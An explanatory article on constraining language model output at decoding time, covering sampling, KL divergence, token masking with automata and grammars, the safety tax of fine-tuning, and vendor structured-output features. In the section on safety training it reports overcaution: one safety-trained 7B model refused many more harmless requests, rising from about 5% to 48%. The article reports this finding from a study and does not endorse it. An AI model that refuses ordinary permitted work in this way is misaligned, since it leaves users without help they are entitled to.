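# Constraining language models at decoding time: can it guarantee requirements and keep the model's general abilities?

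## How language models generate text, and where control can be applied

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. A second, much simpler program uses those probabilities to write an answer piece by piece. Decoding-time control changes the second program and leaves the language model as it is. Developers use it to make output meet a requirement, such as that a reply be data other software can read, that a translation contain a client's approved term, or that a chatbot not insult anyone. They could also retrain the model, or simply instruct it. Advocates of decoding-time control hope it can guarantee the requirement and preserve the model's general abilities. Whether it can do both depends largely on how a model produces text.

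### Tokens, probabilities and the choice of the next token

Language models read and write tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A vocabulary usually contains between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026). The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so all the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Every token therefore has some chance of appearing, even one that makes no sense in context, so a program that samples from the unaltered probabilities can never rule out an output entirely.

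Once it has the probabilities, the program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit. Researchers call this autoregressive generation. The probability of a whole output y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in the light of the tokens before it:

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × … = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

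Take a toy model that always writes three tokens, with these probabilities (the remaining rows make no difference to the example):

| Text so far | Probabilities for the next token |
|---|---|
| nothing | The 0.6, A 0.4 |
| The | cat 0.4, dog 0.35, bird 0.25 |
| A | cat 0.9, dog 0.1 |
| The cat | slept 0.5, ran 0.3, sat 0.2 |
| A cat | slept 0.8, ran 0.2 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Here it writes "The cat slept", which has probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12. But "A cat slept" is more than twice as probable, at 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288. Greedy decoding misses it because "The" is more probable at the first step and the method can't revise earlier choices. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives this early loss of good sequences as the method's main disadvantage. Beam search partly fixes this by keeping several unfinished outputs at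 each step and dropping the least probable ones. If it kept two, it would hold "A cat" (0.36) and "The cat" (0.24) after the second step and finish with "A cat slept".

Sampling draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Over many runs, the toy model would write "A cat slept" 28.8% of the time and "The cat slept" 12% of the time, matching the product formula. Drawing one token at a time yields an exact sample from the distribution over whole texts. This is no longer guaranteed if a program interferes with the individual draws.

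Pure sampling, though, sometimes draws an implausible token. Aboulalaâ supposes that such tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. A text of 500 tokens will then almost certainly contain at least one (the chance of avoiding them all is 0.97⁵⁰⁰), and the model continues from it as it would from any other token. Most systems therefore adjust the probabilities before drawing. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results; at T = 0.5 the toy model's 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, commonly 0.9 to 0.95, and discards the others. So even in ordinary use, a small program changes the model's probabilities before each token is drawn. The stage at which it runs, after all training is over, is called decoding time.

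### What pretraining supplies

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its probabilities. Pretraining sets them by running through an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting them to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nothing in this objective measures truth. High probability means that a sentence is typical, as Aboulalaâ stresses, and a typical sentence may be false. But predicting all kinds of text well requires much of what their writers knew, so the resulting model can translate, summarise, answer exam questions and write programs without separate training for each task.

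"General abilities" means how well the model does on tasks unrelated to the requirement being imposed. Nobody can list all such tasks, so researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, as stand-ins. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), for example, used six, covering common-sense completion of everyday situations, truthfulness, academic knowledge, instruction following, the resolution of ambiguous pronouns, and Python programming. A controlled model that matches the original on all six may still have lost an ability that none of them tests.

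The original in such comparisons is the base model, p, a pretrained model whose weights stay fixed. In practice, its developer has often already trained it further to act as an assistant.

Benchmarks compare scores. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the probabilities themselves. For a controlled model q and a base model p it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) × log( q(y) / p(y) ),

summed over all possible outputs y. Suppose the base model answers a question "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2, and that control evens this out to 0.5 and 0.5. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Despite its use as a measure of distance it is not symmetric: with p and q exchanged, the same example gives 0.193. The direction matters most when control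 forbids something outright. If q never answers "yes", then KL(q‖p) = ln(1/0.2) = 1.61, but KL(p‖q) is infinite, because p sometimes gives an answer to which q assigns no probability at all.

### Hard and soft constraints

Requirements come in two forms. A hard constraint is a yes-or-no condition, C, that every output must meet. For example, a reply may have to be valid JSON, a text format for exchanging data between programs, with fields for a name and an e-mail address, or a German translation may have to contain the word "Haftung" wherever the English contract has "liability". A soft constraint is a graded score that makes some outputs more likely without excluding the rest. For example, the decoding program can use a classifier's toxicity ratings to make insults rarer, or a sentiment scorer to make product descriptions more cheerful.

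Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, make much the same distinction. They describe a hard constraint as a binary indicator that rules out infeasible sentences, and a soft constraint as a measure of similarity to what the user asked for. They regard hard constraints as more difficult to build for, but warn that models are likely to drop some soft constraints during generation, especially when there are several that are largely unrelated. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, call the strict kind "constrained" generation and the graded kind "controlled" generation.

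A developer can turn a classifier's score into a yes-or-no rule by setting a cut-off, such as rejecting any text rated above 0.5 for toxicity. The rule is a hard constraint on the score, but it blocks toxic text only as reliably as the classifier detects it.

### Three places to impose a requirement

One way to control a model is to change its weights through further training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of the desired behaviour. Reinforcement learning scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to favour those that scored well. When it uses human feedback, the scores come from a second model trained on people's preferences. Both methods require access to the weights, suitable data and a lot of computing power. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Weights to Activations* that tuning all the parameters of models such as Llama 3 (8 to 70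 billion parameters) or DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) takes a lot of hardware. Techniques such as LoRA need fewer resources because they train only a small number of parameters, but they still need a training pipeline. Because softmax gives every token some probability, training alone can make violations rare but cannot rule them out.

Retraining can also make a model lose abilities it already had, which is harder to notice. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, dozens of times under different settings, and tracked its scores on six unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning improved the new skills but substantially weakened the old ones. Reinforcement learning reached similar performance on the new tasks and left the old scores nearly unchanged. The KL divergence between the base model and the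 retrained one, measured on the new task, predicted the loss. A curve fitted to it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-classification experiment, and for 71% in the language models. In the toy experiment, the researchers could also identify the correct labelling closest to the base model, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They tested only one language model, and a small one, but found the same contrast between the two kinds of training in a robot-control model, OpenVLA 7B. The damage to general abilities therefore seems to depend on how far the training moves the model, rather than on retraining as such.

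**The prompt.** An instruction in the prompt needs only the ability to send text, adds a little computation for the extra words, and can be removed by deleting it. Its weakness is reliability. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes that minor changes of wording can shift performance considerably, and Ostermann and colleagues add that the order of the examples in the prompt is another source of instability. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in its *Structured outputs* documentation that even careful prompting may produce invalid JSON, missing fields or the wrong type of data. A program that has to parse the reply may crash on a missing bracket that would not bother a human reader.

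At the decoding step, a controlling program reads the model's token probabilities and changes them before each token is drawn. It can set the probability of forbidden tokens to zero, or raise and lower probabilities according to a learned score. The model needs no further training, although a learned scorer does, and switching off the program immediately restores the base model. The program adds computation at every token of every output.

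This route requires access to the next-token probabilities, or a provider willing to apply the constraints itself. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights has that access, but customers of hosted models often do not. Welleck and colleagues observed in 2024 that providers were increasingly withholding the probabilities, partly for security. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page still describes a parameter that adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any chosen token, and a value of −100 effectively bans the token. Support for such parameters varies by model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature and top-p settings, and any request for token probabilities, unless they turn off the model's reasoning, which they cannot do with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

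Customers can still control the format of the output despite these restrictions. They can send OpenAI a schema, a description of the fields and data types that the JSON must have, and the company promises that the output will match it. Anthropic offers the same service and says it uses constrained decoding. Both companies thus let outsiders impose a hard constraint on format, though they support only part of the schema language. For a custom scorer that needs the full probabilities at every token, the practical option is usually a model with open weights.

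Activation steering can also control the text, by intervening between the weights and the output. It adds a vector to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before the logits, to push the text towards some tone or attitude. Ostermann and colleagues treat it as a distinct form of adaptation. Like decoding-time control, it is reversible and leaves the weights unchanged. But it acts before softmax, so it can only shift probabilities, and a strict ban still has to come from the decoding program.

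### How decoding-time control arose

The idea comes from machine translation, where a customer may insist on particular terminology. Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, extended beam search so that the translation contained the words or phrases a user had specified, without changing the model's parameters or training data. Their method needed more beams as the number of constraints grew. Post and Vilar (2018), in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, needed only a single beam of constant size. Translations could still lack fluency because a forced phrase may not agree with the rest of its sentence, a problem that *End-to-End Lexically Constrained Machine Translation for Morphologically Rich Languages* (2021) finds worst in heavily inflected languages. Once general-purpose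 models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 had arrived, researchers wanted to control sentiment, topic and tone without fine-tuning the whole model for each attribute. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) combined GPT-2 with a separate attribute model according to the rule p(x | a) ∝ p(x) × p(a | x), which favours a text x if it is likely under the language model and likely to have attribute a under the attribute model. Two years later, Yang and Klein's FUDGE, which *Plug and Play with Prompts* (2024) lists among its forerunners, used a classifier to raise the probability of tokens that made the attribute more likely to appear later in the text. Kumar, Malmi and colleagues (2021) noted that fine-tuning took significant computation and was sometimes infeasible for lack of suitable data. They proposed a "flexible and modular" algorithm to control several attributes at once without changing the pretrained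 model.

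## The argument for control at decoding time, premise by premise

People who favour decoding-time control usually give several reasons for it at once. Taken one at a time, the reasons make an argument with four premises:

1. A program outside the model can check the requirement, even on output that is still unfinished.
2. A sampler that consults this program can give every violation a probability of exactly zero, which training cannot do.
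3. The model's weights stay as they were, so its general abilities survive.
4. The check is separate from the model, so developers can add it, exchange it for another, or combine several.

If all four hold, a developer gets a guaranteed requirement and an undamaged model, and can change the requirement later without touching the model.

Premise 1 is more plausible for some requirements than for others. The checker (the program that decides which next tokens the constraint still allows) can enforce a ban on a word just by looking for that word. A rule that a translation must contain "Haftung" takes more work, because an unfinished translation without the word has not yet broken the rule, and the checker must make sure that the word can still appear before the text ends. Nobody has such a program for harmlessness. A reply that begins "To get into a locked car, first" may go on to recommend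 a locksmith. A learned scorer has to predict from the fragment whether the full reply will be harmful, and its prediction can be wrong.

### Why training cannot reach zero

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) supports premise 2 with a simple example, in which the output must never contain the token "bad". A developer could sample many texts from the base model, throw away those that contain "bad", and fine-tune the model on the rest. The new model would write "bad" less often, but softmax would still give the token a positive probability at every step. The same is true of PPO and DPO, two common ways of training on human preferences. Token masking rules out "bad" completely by setting its probability to zero at each step and rescaling the others.

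A model that breaks a rule once in 10,000 replies will break it about a hundred times a day in a service that sends a million replies a day. Top-p sampling sets some probabilities to zero, but only for tokens that are unlikely in that context, so it can still pick a forbidden token that has a high probability.

Kim and colleagues note that a guarantee is easy to achieve on its own, since a model that always gave the same acceptable sentence would meet the constraint perfectly. They therefore also want control to distort the base model's probabilities as little as possible, and they prove that for some rules no efficient token-by-token model can match this ideal exactly.

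### Four strengths of guarantee

The strongest guarantee is that every output y that the controlled model q can produce meets the requirement C. Kim and colleagues write this as q(y) > 0 ⇒ C(y) = 1. This guarantee makes sense only if a program can correctly decide whether an output meets C, as it can for valid JSON.

A weaker form of the guarantee replaces C with a learned cost, c(y), such as a harm rating from a trained model, and gives probability zero to any output whose cost exceeds a limit. As with the toxicity cut-off described earlier, this guarantees only that the rating stays within the limit.

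A bound on the expected violation, E[c(y)] ≤ d, is weaker still because it limits only the average. With costs between 0 and 1 and d = 0.01, one reply in a hundred may have the maximum cost if the other 99 have zero cost. But because costs are never negative, at most a fraction d/t of outputs can have a cost of t or more, so here at most 2% can have a cost of 0.5 or more. The training method Safe RLHF uses average costs of this kind. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, describe it as balancing helpfulness against harmfulness costs with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for enforcing a limit while optimising something else.

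The weakest claim is that a method had a high success rate in tests. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model that, according to an automated judge, gave no unsafe reply to any of the 313 harmful requests in the StrongReject benchmark. Even if the judge was always right, the true failure rate on similar requests could be almost 1%, at 95% confidence, and it could be higher on other kinds of requests.

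Training can aim for a low average penalty for violations and reach a high measured rate of compliance. Decoding-time control can do better, but it gives the strongest guarantee only where premise 1 holds in full. With a learned scorer, it can guarantee at most that every output will pass the scorer.

### Three senses in which abilities can survive

"Its general abilities survive" is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the relative probabilities of allowed outputs are unchanged, so if the base model gives one valid reply three times the probability of another, the controlled model does too. It may mean that accuracy on the constrained task is unchanged, so a model answers as many mathematics questions correctly in JSON as in plain text. Or it may mean that behaviour is unchanged on prompts where the rule does not apply.

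Premises 1 and 2 can hold without any of these. For example, a sampler can guarantee valid JSON and still fill every field with nonsense. Premise 3 is usually meant to cover all three, but fixed weights guarantee only the last, because switching the checker off restores the base model for every other prompt. Fine-tuning can't guarantee this, because it changes the weights used for every prompt.

Even this depends on being able to switch the checker off. A developer can turn on a JSON rule only for the requests that need it. But a harmlessness rule has to stay on for every request, since nobody knows in advance which ones will lead to harm, so there are no other prompts on which the model runs without the rule.

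Under premise 4, removing or exchanging a check requires only that it make no lasting change to the model. Combining checks also depends on the distribution, because if one rule skews the probabilities among the allowed outputs, each further rule can add to the skew.

### How much ability does training cost?

Premise 3 supports decoding-time control only if training damages the model's general abilities. Researchers call this damage the alignment tax, or the safety tax when the training is for safety. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the model's score on a set of general tests before the training minus its score afterwards.

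Safety training can greatly reduce a model's general abilities. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The reasoning training had raised its average score on three mathematics and science benchmarks from 40.76 to 63.40, but it had also raised the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully from 16.7% to 60.4%. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model with five passes through 1,000 harmful questions paired with short refusals. Harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but the average score fell to 32.49, lower than before the reasoning training. When they instead used SafeChain, a dataset whose refusals follow a long chain of reasoning, the score fell only to 56.31, but the model still answered 30.8% of the harmful questions harmfully.

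This recipe was crude, since the training data contained no ordinary questions. Huang and colleagues also guessed that training text does less damage when it resembles what the model would have written anyway. One result fits this guess. SafeChain's reasoning came from a DeepSeek-R1 model, and when they used the dataset on another DeepSeek-R1 model, its science score fell by just one point. Its harmful answers did not fall much either, from 50.7% to 42.1%.

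Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the guess on the smaller s1.1-7B. They had the model rephrase three safety datasets in its own words, then trained it on the results. Sun, Zhang and colleagues changed the training step instead. They used a small sample of general examples to estimate which directions of change in the weights affect general abilities, and subtracted the part of each safety update that lay along those directions. If g is the safety update and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the protected directions, they apply g − UUᵀg instead of g. They say this protects the chosen abilities only to first order, meaning for small steps.

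| Model and safety training | Ability measured | Before | Plain training | Improved training | Share of loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal (Xie and colleagues) | four reasoning tests | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% |
| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | four reasoning tests | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | four reasoning tests | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Sun, Zhang and colleagues) | following instructions | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 | 97% |
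| Llama 3.1-8B | following instructions | 67.28 | 43.25 | 57.67 | 60% |

The 97% makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it comes from a single benchmark. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the same Qwen model scored 73.50 before safety training, 72.14 after plain safety training and 70.64 after the improved method.

Sun, Liu and colleagues came closest to training a model for safety without reducing its general abilities. They used reinforcement learning, mixed ordinary reasoning problems into the training, and corrected the safety update whenever it conflicted with the update for reasoning. Average general scores went from 45.94 to 47.39 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 65.50 to 64.82 at 7 billion and from 73.35 to 73.84 at 14 billion. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.3 points on MMLU. But the 7-billion-parameter model also refused many more harmless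 requests, a loss to users that mathematics and coding tests don't measure. Its refusal rate on these requests rose from 4.67% to 47.67%. Adding harmless requests to the training data lowered the rate to 22.33%, still nearly five times the original.

Other work from 2026 also suggests that making a model safer need not greatly reduce its general abilities. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the loss comes from training on fixed examples, even ones the model wrote itself. They instead train on replies the model produces as it learns, and report a better trade-off between safety and reasoning, with gains of 8.85 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5.49 on a 0.6-billion one. Latif and colleagues made a 3-billion-parameter model safer with only 30 training prompts and largely kept its accuracy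 in mathematics. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic alignment data during pretraining, with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

So better training now removes between a fifth and nearly all of the measured loss, depending on the data, the model and the test. Avoiding that loss is still a reason to leave the weights unchanged, but a weaker one than it seemed from the 2025 figures.

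### Fixed weights do not fix behaviour

Premise 3 also has a problem, because a token that the checker forces becomes context for every later token. In the toy model described earlier, suppose a rule forbids starting with "A". The text must then start with "The". The weights are unchanged, but the probability that the next word is "cat" is now 0.4 instead of the 0.9 it would have been after "A".

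The effect also occurs in real models. Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, has a switch that turns reasoning off by placing an empty reasoning section, only a few tokens long, at the start of the reply. Latif and colleagues compared the two settings on identical weights and found more unsafe final answers with reasoning on at all four model sizes. The rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model. The difference was statistically significant at the three smaller sizes. The inserted tokens made the model safer here, but nothing ensures that other insertions will.

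On 500 harmful requests, Fu and colleagues found that adding a safety instruction changed a small Qwen3 model's next-token probabilities most in the first ten tokens of the reply and much less after about the thirtieth. Some of the largest changes were at openers such as "Sure" and "Here", and at formatting marks such as the asterisks that produce bold type. Format rules often determine these first tokens. Fu and colleagues did not test constrained decoding, but their result makes it plausible that a layout rule could change whether a model refuses. A strict schema with no field for a refusal makes an ordinary refusal impossible.

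### Telling the model the rule first

The difficulty arises partly because the base model computes its probabilities as if there were no rule, and the checker then overrides them. One alternative is to state the rule in the prompt and train the model to follow such statements. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023) proposed this method, called InstructCTG, in *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*. They objected that decoding-time methods can lower text quality, slow generation and handle new kinds of constraint poorly.

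To get training data, they took ordinary sentences and automatically identified the constraints each one already met, such as containing certain keywords or having a certain length. They turned these constraints into instructions ("Write something with the following keywords") and fine-tuned T0-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model, to produce the sentence from the instruction, without changing how the model decodes.

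InstructCTG met keyword constraints 97.5% of the time, compared with 97.9% for NeuroLogic, a decoding-time search method that took more than four times as long. InstructCTG's text was also more fluent, with a perplexity of 12.6 against 21.8. (Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model, so lower is better.) Zhou and colleagues attribute the search methods' lower fluency to discarding most candidates early, which tends to leave a poor sentence overall.

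This is good evidence that a model writes better when the rule is part of its input. But instructing the model doesn't guarantee compliance, since it met the rules 97.5% of the time in testing. NeuroLogic, at 97.9%, doesn't guarantee it either, presumably because a search that keeps only a few candidates can end without an acceptable one. The instructed model did worse on rules it hadn't been trained on. When Zhou and colleagues left length constraints out of the training, it met them 82% of the time, or 88% with five examples in the prompt. InstructCTG also retrains the model, so it may weaken the model's general abilities too.

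A developer can combine prompting or training with a check at decoding time. Kim and colleagues first use the prompting or training to improve the text and make acceptable outputs more likely, then sample repeatedly until an output passes the check, which guarantees that it meets the requirement.

### Does KL divergence track the loss of ability?

KL divergence from the base model might offer a way to estimate lost ability without running dozens of benchmarks. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it predicted forgetting after retraining. In *CANS*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked whether it also tracks lost ability when the model isn't retrained. Their method, a form of activation steering, multiplies the output of each neuron in certain layers by its own factor, so some neurons count for more and others for less.

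To test the link between KL divergence and general ability, Wu and colleagues doubled the output of 8,000 neurons at a time in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, choosing groups with different estimated influence on the model's predictions. For each group, they measured the KL divergence on continuations of general text and ran tests of general ability. Scores tended to be lower when divergence was larger. They treat low divergence as a proxy for preserved ability, but say it guarantees nothing about particular tasks.

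They then used the proxy, Fⱼ, to choose the scaling factors. Each neuron's change is proportional to gⱼ / (Fⱼ + λ), where gⱼ estimates how much scaling neuron j helps the target behaviour, Fⱼ estimates how much that scaling disturbs the model's predictions on general text, and λ is a small constant that prevents extreme values. In Qwen3-4B, this cut the success rate of harmful requests from 15.50% to 1.75%, while the average ability score fell from 74.48 to 73.37. Ignoring Fⱼ and scaling the selected neurons equally cut the success rate to 1.50%, but ability fell to 71.55. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ability fell by 3.56 points with the proxy and 8.56 without it, for about the same safety.

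One rival method, AurA, reduced the success rate of harmful requests to the Llama model to zero, but it also reduced the model's average ability score from 68.87 to 12.25. That is not far from the useless model that always gives the same acceptable sentence. AurA involves no retraining, so avoiding retraining is not enough to preserve a model's general abilities.

Wu and colleagues computed KL(p‖q), the direction of KL divergence that is infinite under an outright ban. The correlation they found is therefore for changes that ban nothing, and their measure does not carry over directly to hard constraints.

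## What a guarantee is: blocking every token that would break the rule

Token masking is the usual way to give violations a probability of exactly zero, as premise 2 requires. Before each draw, the checker must identify which tokens could still lead to an output that meets the rule. A short proof shows that the method works if the checker is correct, but real checkers often cover only part of the rule.

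### Token masking step by step

Suppose the output must be exactly "true" or "false". A program first compiles this rule into a finite automaton, which is a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a character. Each state represents the text written so far, such as nothing, "t", "tr" or "f". The letter "t" leads from the starting state to "t", and "r" leads from there to "tr". The output may end only in the states "true" and "false".

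The model writes tokens, though, and one token can cover several arrows. Take a vocabulary of seven tokens plus an end token, with these probabilities at the first step:

| Token | Model's probability | Allowed | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 | no | 0 |
| true | 0.20 | yes | 0.80 |
| fast | 0.10 | no | 0 |
| se | 0.06 | no | 0 |
| end | 0.05 | no | 0 |
| rue | 0.04 | no | 0 |
| fal | 0.03 | yes | 0.12 |
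| t | 0.02 | yes | 0.08 |

The checker tests a token by following its characters through the automaton. "true" passes and moves the automaton along four arrows in one step. "fast" fails at its third letter because the only arrow after "fa" is "l". The probabilities of the allowed tokens add up to 0.25 (the allowed mass), and dividing each probability by 0.25 makes them add up to 1.

If the sampler draws "fal", only "se" can follow. Rescaling raises its probability to 1, even if the model gave it 0.001. The checker then allows only the end token, and the output is "false". Rescaling at each step can also distort the relative probabilities of the valid answers, which is a separate problem from validity.

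A finite automaton cannot handle arbitrarily deep nesting because it has a fixed number of states. JSON allows lists inside lists, and the checker must track every open bracket. A context-free grammar can describe this nesting because its rules can refer to themselves. For example, a rule can define a value as a number, a string or a list of values. The grammar's checker is a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to the finite automaton. Each opening bracket puts an entry on the stack and each closing bracket takes one off. After `[[1,2],[3` the stack holds two entries, so the checker allows `]` but not `}` or the end of the text. Masking, rescaling and drawing work as before.

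### Why the guarantee holds

A text is completable if some continuation turns it into a valid output. The empty text is completable if at least one valid output exists, and the mask allows only tokens that keep the text completable, so by induction the text is completable at every step. The mask allows the end token only when the text is valid, so every output that ends is valid. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, give this proof for context-free grammars. The proof does not depend on how good the model is.

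The guarantee depends on a sound checker, one that accepts only outputs meeting the requirement. If a developer's grammar permits a comma after the last item of a list, which JSON forbids, masking will still allow invalid JSON.

The checker must also recognise dead ends, which are texts that contain no error yet but have no valid completion. For example, a schema might have an optional field for a whole number that is both above 5 and below 3. An object without the field is valid, but once the model has written the field's name, no value fits. A checker that looks only for errors so far will allow the name and then have to forbid every token. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) avoids this by counting a token as valid only if it leads to a live state, meaning one with some path to an accepting state.

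A vocabulary can create dead ends too. Without "se" in the example above, no allowed token could follow "fal". Moskal, Nori and colleagues note in *LLGuidance* that real vocabularies include a token for every byte, so the model can always spell out the rest of a word. The order of operations also matters. If top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.5 ran before the mask, it would keep only "Yes", which the mask would then block, leaving no token to draw.

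The proof covers only outputs that the model finishes. Almost any character can appear inside a JSON string, so a model may keep writing until it reaches the length limit and leave the string unclosed. A checker could count the remaining tokens and force a valid ending before they run out, if the limit leaves room for one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents such a safeguard, and both warn that a reply cut off at the limit may not match the schema.

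Tokens that straddle two grammar symbols are a common source of errors. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) gives the example of the Python text "def foo():", in which a single token might be "oo(", the end of the function's name plus the bracket that opens its parameter list. A checker that tries to fit each token into one symbol will misjudge it. Wrongly rejecting a token only loses some valid outputs, but wrongly accepting one breaks the guarantee. According to *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024), the software library that implements Willard and Louf's method, Outlines, could make such errors because it considered only the most recent symbol. The XGrammar engine reads byte by byte, so a token can begin and end anywhere.

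### Making it fast enough

The simplest checker tests the whole vocabulary at every step, which for Llama 3.1 means about 128,000 tests for each token generated. The CPU can run these tests while the GPU computes the model's next probabilities, and if the mask is ready in time, it adds almost no delay. Moskal and colleagues put the available time at 0.1 to 10 milliseconds, depending on the model, the hardware and the number of simultaneous requests.

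Outlines finds the tokens that can follow each state of the automaton in advance and stores them in a list. In the example, "true", "t" and "fal" can follow the starting state, "rue" can follow the state "t", and "se" can follow the state "fal". During generation the program only has to look up the list for the current state, so the average time needed to find the allowed tokens no longer grows with the vocabulary. But the preparation can be slow. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, measured median compilation times of about 3.5 to 8 seconds per schema.

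A pushdown automaton's stack can grow to any depth, so no system can store a list of allowed tokens for every possible stack. But Dong and colleagues found that the top of the stack usually determines whether a token is allowed. With Llama 3.1 and the JSON grammar, only 1,134 of the 128,000 tokens required checking the rest of the stack, and further analysis of the grammar cut this to 120. Their system, XGrammar, stores the answers for all the others in advance. This and other optimisations cut the time to compute a mask from 65.8 milliseconds to 0.018. In an 8-billion-parameter model handling one request, masking raised the time per token from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds.

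The llguidance library instead arranges the vocabulary as a tree, in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. If the rule calls for digits, the checker rejects the letter "a" once and skips every longer token that starts with it, such as "an" and "ant". Moskal and colleagues report an average of about 50 microseconds per mask and a start-up time of 2 milliseconds. The llguidance 1.7.5 documentation also gives about 50 microseconds per token.

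AI agents also need quick compilation, because they may choose among hundreds of software tools, each with its own schema, and the set changes from request to request. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reuses the parts that grammars share and compiles other parts only when the output reaches them. This cut compilation from more than a second to about 10 milliseconds, and function calls took at most 6% longer than without constraints. In the same paper's tests, llguidance needed about 250 microseconds per token for one format and more than 1,000 for another, far above the 50 its developers report. Each team chose its own test, so the ranking of the engines is uncertain, but for ordinary formats speed is no longer a serious objection to masking.

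Masking can even save time when the schema leaves only one possible continuation, such as the name of a required field, because the engine can write it without running the model. Geng and colleagues found that generation with Guidance, a library that does this, took 6 to 9 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 to 17 for the same model without constraints.

An awkwardly written grammar can still be slow to enforce. Alpay and Senturk compare two grammars that both allow any string of a's and b's, and so always produce the same masks. One builds the string a letter at a time and needs a constant amount of work per token. The other builds it by joining any two shorter strings. If the parser records every way of joining them, the work per token grows with the square of the string's length.

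### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reported that a version of GPT-4o trained to follow complicated schemas matched them in 93% of the company's tests. Adding a mask compiled from the schema raised this to 100%, as premise 2 would predict. Anthropic launched its own version in November 2025. Its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) promised a match with the exact structure "without any impact to model performance", but gave no measurements to support the claim about performance.

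OpenAI and Anthropic both document exceptions. Replies that reach the length limit may be incomplete, and both companies let the model refuse on safety grounds even if the refusal doesn't match the schema. OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate field, and Anthropic marks it with a stop reason. A developer who writes the grammar can avoid the conflict between refusing and following the format by making a refusal one of the valid outputs. Moskal and colleagues do this in a sample grammar that accepts either an address in JSON or text beginning "Sorry, I can't help you".

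Anthropic also warns that when a field must take one of a fixed list of values, the reply may capitalise the value differently from the schema, for example "Conversation Topic 3" instead of "Conversation topic 3". Software can detect a refusal or a cut-off reply from the stop reason, but not this mismatch, so developers have to ignore capitalisation when they compare values.

Anthropic doesn't support some parts of JSON Schema, including recursive schemas (those that refer to themselves), minimum and maximum values for numbers, limits on string length, and minimum list lengths above one. OpenAI's 2024 announcement includes a recursive schema as a supported example. Anthropic also limits schema complexity, because each optional field roughly doubles part of the compiled grammar. A request may contain at most 24 optional fields across its strict schemas, and compilation stops after 180 seconds.

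Anthropic's programming libraries partly make up for the missing features. If a number must be at least 100, most of them remove that condition from the schema, add it to the field's description as an instruction to the model, and enforce the rest with a mask. Some then check the finished reply against the original schema. The mask therefore guarantees the rest of the schema, but not that the number is at least 100.

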